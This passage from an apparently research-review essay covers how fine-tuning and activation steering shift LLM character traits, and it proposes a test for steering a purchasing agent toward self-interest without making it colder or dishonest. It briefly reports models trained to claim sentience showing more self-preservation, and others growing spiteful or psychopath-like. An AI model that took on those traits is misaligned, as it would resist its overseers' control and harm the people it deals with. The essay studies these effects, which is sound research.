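The sharing is only partial. In Gemma, directions from each of seven characters predicted the others' preferences better than the similarity of their tastes would suggest, but the predictions leaned toward the tastes of the character they came from. Sharing may also depend on the model. In Qwen-3.5-122B, directions barely transferred between the default assistant and a version that Gilg and colleagues had fine-tuned to be sadistic, with correlations of −0.10 one way and 0.05 the other. But a direction from ordinary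 Llama-3.1-8B did transfer to versions with characters trained into them, so such training doesn't always create separate mechanisms.

Overlap between activations can also be misleading because it may reflect the subject under discussion. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) ran statements through three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The statements did or didn't fit one of 14 personas, such as an agreeable person, a utilitarian or a conservative. The two kinds of statement were easiest to tell apart in the last third of the layers. The researchers then searched the activations in Llama 3's final layer for the entries that best identified each persona. The five ethical positions shared 17.6% of all 4,096 entries, the four political personas shared 9.4%, and the Big Five traits shared 7.6%.

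These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many entries identified each persona. If each ethical position had a random 70% of the entries, all five would share about 17% by chance. Among the political personas, liberals and conservatives overlapped the most, which suggests that the shared entries represent politics more than any particular opinion. Cintas and colleagues did not change the activations, so we don't know whether the entries affect behaviour.

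### Where the character explanation falls short

The explanation does worse at predicting which traits will move together. In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, spillover could differ between training methods that targeted the same trait. Some links make sense for a character. Training models to claim they were sentient raised their self-preservation by 1.10, and a character with feelings has more reason to want to survive. But training for virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they show, raised spitefulness by 0.56. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive".

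A defender of this explanation could reasonably say that each method provides different evidence about the character, but then knowing the target trait isn't enough to predict the character. The explanation may also work better before chatbot training. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, spillover from eight examples in the prompt correlated with spillover from fine-tuning at 0.67, compared with only 0.16 in the chatbot version.

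Behaviour in the money games is also hard to explain as that of a familiar character. Some of the Qwen3-32B models trained on antisocial documents answered like psychopaths but gave away nearly all their money. Limiting movement along the Assistant Axis did not close the gap in trust between models trained on prosocial and antisocial documents. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three empathy directions accounted for only about 3% of the squared length of the change that persona prompts made to the activations.

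The findings about activations count less against the character explanation if a character is spread over many directions. The ten features that Wang and colleagues found were related but not equivalent, and no single one matched the behaviour of any of the badly trained models. Suppose a change of character has equal parts along 20 directions at right angles to each other. Each direction accounts for 5% of the change's squared length, so blocking one leaves the other 95% untouched. Three directions that fully belonged to the character would together account for only 15%. The capping result is therefore weak evidence against the explanation. The 3% for empathy is low even by this standard, but the mismatched measurements make it hard to draw a conclusion from that.

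A weakness of this reply is that almost any group of directions can be interpreted as a character after the fact. Marks and colleagues warn of a related bias. Features that models reuse from their original training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find too much evidence for familiar characters.

A better test is to predict the effects before training. Hunter and colleagues asked models whether training on one trait would raise or lower another, using different prompts, including one that explained the persona selection model. Across all the prompts, the models predicted the direction correctly about 60% of the time. This is weak support for the idea that the traits travel together as parts of a character, although a model may be unable to report which character its training will select.

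The character explanation so far accounts well for large changes after training on flagrantly bad examples but poorly for links between everyday traits, so it gives little guidance about a purchasing agent that has only learned to bargain harder. Researchers could test that case by training two copies of the agent on the same tough counter-offers. The prompts for one copy would explain that it is buying for a hospital with a fixed budget, while the prompts for the other would give no reason. If the character explanation is right, the hospital's agent should stay warmer than the other copy toward a supplier whose harvest failed, because its training examples are weaker evidence of a cold character. If both copies become equally cold, the more likely cause would be the tone of the counter-offers or a direct overlap between the traits.

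## Whether one trait can be adjusted alone

Engineers who want a tougher purchasing agent need a way to make a model more self-interested without making it colder, whatever links the two traits. The obvious method is to project the unwanted trait out of the steering vector. They could also remove only the largest overlaps, add a second vector to cancel the side effect, or use a narrower tool than a vector for the whole trait. Each method has drawbacks, and the published tests are less reassuring than they first appear.

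### Projecting out everything else

Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried to change how a character's gender affects giving without changing the effect of anything else. Llama-3.1-8B played a Dictator Game in which a $10 transfer left both players with $30. The prompts randomly varied the dictator's gender and age, whether the dictator would meet the recipient afterwards, and whether the rules allowed taking as well as giving. The final version, Ma's *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (2026), reports the same experiment. The method has five steps:

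1. Subtract the average activations for male characters from those for female characters.
2. Project the vectors for age, rules and meeting out of the result.
3. Build a decision vector by subtracting the average activations when the model gave nothing from those when it gave $10.
4. Keep only the part of the gender vector that lies along the decision vector.
5. Multiply this part by a chosen strength and add it to the activations during the game.

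Step 4 undoes step 2. Suppose the cleaned vectors for gender and age are (4, 3) and (−3, 4), which are at right angles, and the decision vector is (1, 0). Their parts along the decision vector are (4, 0) and (−3, 0), which lie on the same line. Whichever variable is chosen, the resulting vector pushes the model toward giving or away from it.

Without steering, 571 of 1,000 games passed a check on the model's arithmetic. The model gave half in 65% of these games and nothing in the rest. The odds of giving were 2.9 times as high when the rules allowed only giving, and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet. The odds were 1.24 times as high for female characters as for male ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

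Ma then tried 61 steering strengths, from −30 to 30, at each of 31 layers, and ran 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations. The gap between female and male characters was statistically significant in 320 combinations. In 284 of these, no other variable's effect changed significantly, which Ma presents as evidence that steering can control variables separately.

The results look more like what would happen if steering had no effect. Female characters gave more often in 315 of the 320 significant cases, even though many of the pushes were meant to have the opposite effect, and the size of the gap was almost unrelated to the strength of the push (a correlation below 0.05). Without steering, the gap was 0.21 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the true gap were 0.21 in every run, chance alone would make it significant about 20% of the time, nearly always with female characters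 giving more often, compared with the 17% Ma reports.

The arithmetic check supports the same conclusion. The number of games that passed had a standard deviation of 15.3 across the 1,891 combinations, and random variation between games alone would produce 15.4. So neither the layer nor the strength seems to have mattered, probably because very little of the gender vector remained after the projections. Ma describes its contribution to the decision as minuscule.

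Even with a stronger push, the method would have had trouble changing the gap in generosity between male and female characters, because adding the same vector in every game should make both more generous by about the same amount. Researchers could instead ablate the gender direction or add the vector only when the character is female. The random assignment of gender, age and rules is still worth copying, because it keeps the effects of one variable out of another's initial vector.

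### Removing only the large overlaps

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that its directions for the Big Five traits in activation space overlap a good deal, with cosines of 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. Making all five directions orthogonal weakened steering too much, so the paper separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

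The selective method avoids needlessly weakening steering for traits with small overlaps, but it still weakens steering for those with the largest. Projecting extraversion out of openness should leave a push of the same size with 73% of its original effect. Based on the published cosines, projecting out all four other traits would leave about 65%, so most of the loss comes from the one overlap that the selective method also removes. The paper doesn't report how much full separation weakened steering or how far the other traits moved under either method, so we can't tell whether 0.5 is a good threshold.

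Cleaning two vectors against each other, by subtracting from each its projection onto the other, reverses the sign of their overlap instead of removing it. This happened with exploration and interpretation in Llama. If u and w have length 1 and a cosine of c, the cleaned vectors are u − c × w and w − c × u. Each has a squared length of 1 − c², and their dot product is −c × (1 − c²), so their cosine is −c.

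Ha and colleagues found the same reversal in their other two models, from −0.46 to 0.45 in Qwen and from −0.53 to 0.53 in Mistral. They cleaned each vector against both of the others, which makes the formula slightly longer. If a, b and d are the original cosines between x and y, x and z, and y and z, the new cosine between x and y is

−(a − b × d) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − d²))

For emotional reaction and exploration in Llama, a is 0.08, b is −0.29 and d is −0.45, so the formula gives 0.06, the value Ha and colleagues report. It also reproduces their other eight cosines to within 0.01, so the new cosines add no information about the model beyond what was in the old ones.

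The reversal misleads researchers only if they use a cleaned vector to measure the side effect as well as to steer. Suppose selfishness is u = (1, 0) and coldness is w = (0.6, 0.8). Cleaning and rescaling turns them into (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). A push of 5 along the cleaned selfishness vector adds (4, −3) to the activations. Along the original coldness direction, the change is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, as intended. Along the cleaned coldness direction, it is −3, so the model appears to have become much warmer. Researchers should therefore steer with the cleaned selfishness vector and measure the side effect along the original coldness vector.

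Projection can also weaken a vector's effect more than the geometry predicts. Ha and colleagues rescaled their cleaned vectors to the original length, so the interpretation vector should have kept about 86% of its effect on Llama, but it kept only half. The measured increase fell from 0.32 before cleaning to 0.16 after, but each figure is uncertain by about 0.15, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

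Choosing better examples seems to weaken a vector's intended effect less than projection does. When Ha and colleagues matched their examples to reduce the overlaps, the interpretation vector still raised its score by 0.27, compared with 0.29 for unmatched examples. Matching removes overlap that comes from the choice of examples, but not overlap between the traits inside the model. It is therefore the natural first step, and projection can be used for any overlap that remains.

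### Cancelling the side effect

*PERSONA* reports results from steering Qwen 2.5-7B without removing the overlaps between trait vectors. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.60. Steering the model strongly toward nervousness raised its nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The increase in carelessness was 18% of the increase in nervousness, much less than the cosine suggests.

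Part of the reason is that carelessness started near the bottom of the scale, where scores are hard to move. With Hunter and colleagues' conversion, which adjusts for this, the ratio is 37%. Steering can therefore look fairly selective or rather unselective on the same data, depending on the scale, so researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

The side effects also added together when two vectors were combined. At a moderate strength, the "inventive" vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7. Using both raised it by exactly the sum, 8.4 points, and each target trait stayed within a point of its score when its vector was used alone. If this holds generally, engineers can cancel a side effect by adding the right amount of another vector. Suppose one unit of a self-interest vector makes an agent keep $8 more and raises its coldness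 by 2 points, and one unit of a warmth vector makes it keep $1 less and lowers its coldness by 4 points. One unit of self-interest plus half a unit of warmth then leaves coldness unchanged, and the agent keeps $7.50 more.

Projection also subtracts some of the other vector, but it sets the amount using the cosine between the two vectors at one layer. Setting the amount by the model's behaviour accounts for the effects of later layers. This can still fail. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered a model away from sycophancy, adding warmth restored only a little of what the model had lost.

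Side effects are also less regular than main effects. Blas and colleagues steered 13 models along each Big Five trait at ten strengths and fitted straight lines to the scores. The lines fitted at least roughly (R² of 0.75 or more) for 96% of the trends in the targeted trait but only 56% of those in the other traits. Some of the other traits with poor fits may have hardly moved, which is harmless, but others may have moved in ways that a fixed amount of counter-steering can't cancel.

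The summary measure of "leakage" doesn't show whether one trait can be adjusted alone, because it averages correlations rather than the sizes of the changes. A trait that rises by 0.01 points at every step can score as high as one that rises by a full point at every step. The measure also averages the results of pushing toward and away from the target, so a trait that rises in both cases can get a score near zero. The traits only partly followed the patterns psychologists expect in people. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as expected in 10 of the 13 models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions as expected in only one.

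The Big Five fit the purchasing agent poorly. *PERSONA* treats "compassionate" and "self-interested" as opposite ends of agreeableness, and defines the self-interested end as including being competitive, sceptical and direct. Its self-interested vector raised Qwen's score on that trait only from 7.7 to 20.8. On another benchmark, which labels the same end "antagonistic", steering brought Llama-3-8B's score to 4.75 out of 5. The models and tests differ, but a vector that makes an agent antagonistic without making it pursue its own payoff would be the opposite of what the company wants.

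### Narrower features, ablation and training

SAE features, such as Zhang and colleagues' strategy features or Berg and Lulla's manipulation feature, are narrower targets for steering. They are also less reliable, because a search with different scenarios can find mostly different features, and steering with several at once can bring back the broad effects. The strategy features look like the best candidates for changing how an agent bargains, though they may turn out to represent only the stating of a split.

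Ablation can't raise self-interest directly, but it could stop coldness from rising while another vector makes the agent tougher. However, it also removes the trait's normal variation, so an agent with its coldness direction ablated might stay as warm toward an abusive caller as toward a supplier whose harvest failed. Flipping the moral direction in Qwen similarly made its moral ratings worse. Resetting the coldness reading to its value without steering would be gentler than setting it to zero, but it requires running the unsteered model on the same text.

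Training makes a lasting change and lets the company choose exactly what the examples contain. Lu and colleagues' tables of payoffs are probably the narrowest training data for self-interest so far. Steering toward the unwanted trait during training, as Anthropic did with persona vectors, can limit spillover further. But the company would need to train a control copy on neutral data to account for drift, and it can't adjust the result afterwards as it could with a steering vector.

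### A test for the purchasing agent

None of these experiments raised self-interest in bargaining while checking both empathy and honesty, but the test below would do so with existing methods. Llama-3.1-8B is a good starting model because it gives away 46% in the Dictator Game and has a middling score for emotional reactions, so both measures could rise or fall.

**Vectors.** The researchers write 400 bargaining messages in eight equal groups, which combine a tough or soft offer, a warm or curt tone, and a true or false claim about the speaker's limit. Subtracting the average for the 200 soft messages from the average for the 200 tough ones gives a self-interest vector in which tone and honesty balance out. The same messages provide vectors for warmth and honesty. The researchers then compare four interventions:

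- the self-interest vector alone
- the same vector with warmth and honesty projected out
- the self-interest vector plus doses of warmth and honesty, set from behaviour on practice prompts
- a written instruction to get the best price while staying kind and honest

Researchers should compare these interventions at strengths that raise self-interest by the same amount. Otherwise the weakest intervention will seem to affect other traits the least. They could also try combining a vector with the instruction, since Blas and colleagues found that the combination changed personality more than either did alone in 13 of 14 models.

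In the main game, the agent negotiates to buy a good it values at $100 from a seller whose cost is $40, so there is $60 to divide. At a price of $55, the agent gets $45, or 75% of the gains. Failed deals count as zero, because an agent that demands too much earns nothing. In a Dictator Game, the other player can't refuse, and half of the prompts ask how much the agent will keep instead of how much it will give.

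Two further choices distinguish self-interest from hostility. An agent that only wants more money for itself should prefer $60 for itself and $40 for the other player to $55 for itself and $10 for the other. An agent that still cares about others should also choose $60 each over $60 for itself and $10 for the other, because the more generous option doesn't reduce its own payoff.

**Attitudes.** To measure affective empathy, we have the agent reply to suppliers in trouble and to people whose problems don't involve money. Two judges who haven't seen the trait descriptions used to make the vectors rate how warm the replies are. Cognitive empathy needs tests with right answers. In the honesty test, the seller asks whether $80 is the most the agent can pay, when its true limit is $100. The agent can honestly decline to say, but answering yes is a lie. The unsteered model should lie in perhaps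 20% of cases, and more often when it gains more by lying. Otherwise, the test could miss a change in honesty.

As controls, the researchers also steer with 20 random vectors of the same length, and the self-interest vector must have a larger effect than each of them. They repeat the games in three wordings. They also add arithmetic and general knowledge questions, because steering can make a model less accurate on other tasks. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, steering one model toward agreeableness lowered its accuracy on a reasoning test from 83% to 75%. The researchers must choose layers and steering strengths using different prompts from those in the final test.

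Ma sensibly recommends deciding in advance how much other variables may move. The limits below are partly a matter of judgement. They are in standard deviations of the unsteered model's results, except the fluency limit, which comes from Blas and colleagues.

| Measure | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Agent's share of the gains | Rises by at least 0.5 |
| Warmth of replies | Changes by less than 0.1 |
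| Score on cognitive empathy tests | Changes by less than 0.1 |
| Rate of lying | Changes by less than 0.1 |
| Choosing $60 each when kindness is free | Changes by less than 0.1 |
| Average fluency | At least 95% of the unsteered level |

If a model lies in 20% of its replies before steering, a limit of 0.1 allows a change of 4 percentage points in either direction. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval for the change should lie within the limits. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small study can miss a large change. If the replies are independent, the test needs about 1,700 replies per condition for an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero. Using the same prompts with and without steering would reduce that number, but repeating a dozen prompts many times would not replace using a variety of prompts.

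If the plain vector passes, the company can make its agent tougher without any special method. If only the projected or combined vectors pass, self-interest and coldness overlap in this model, but engineers can work around the overlap. If the instruction passes but every vector fails, the problem lies in steering rather than in the traits. The strongest evidence for entanglement would be a model that grows colder or less honest under all four interventions, even when told not to.
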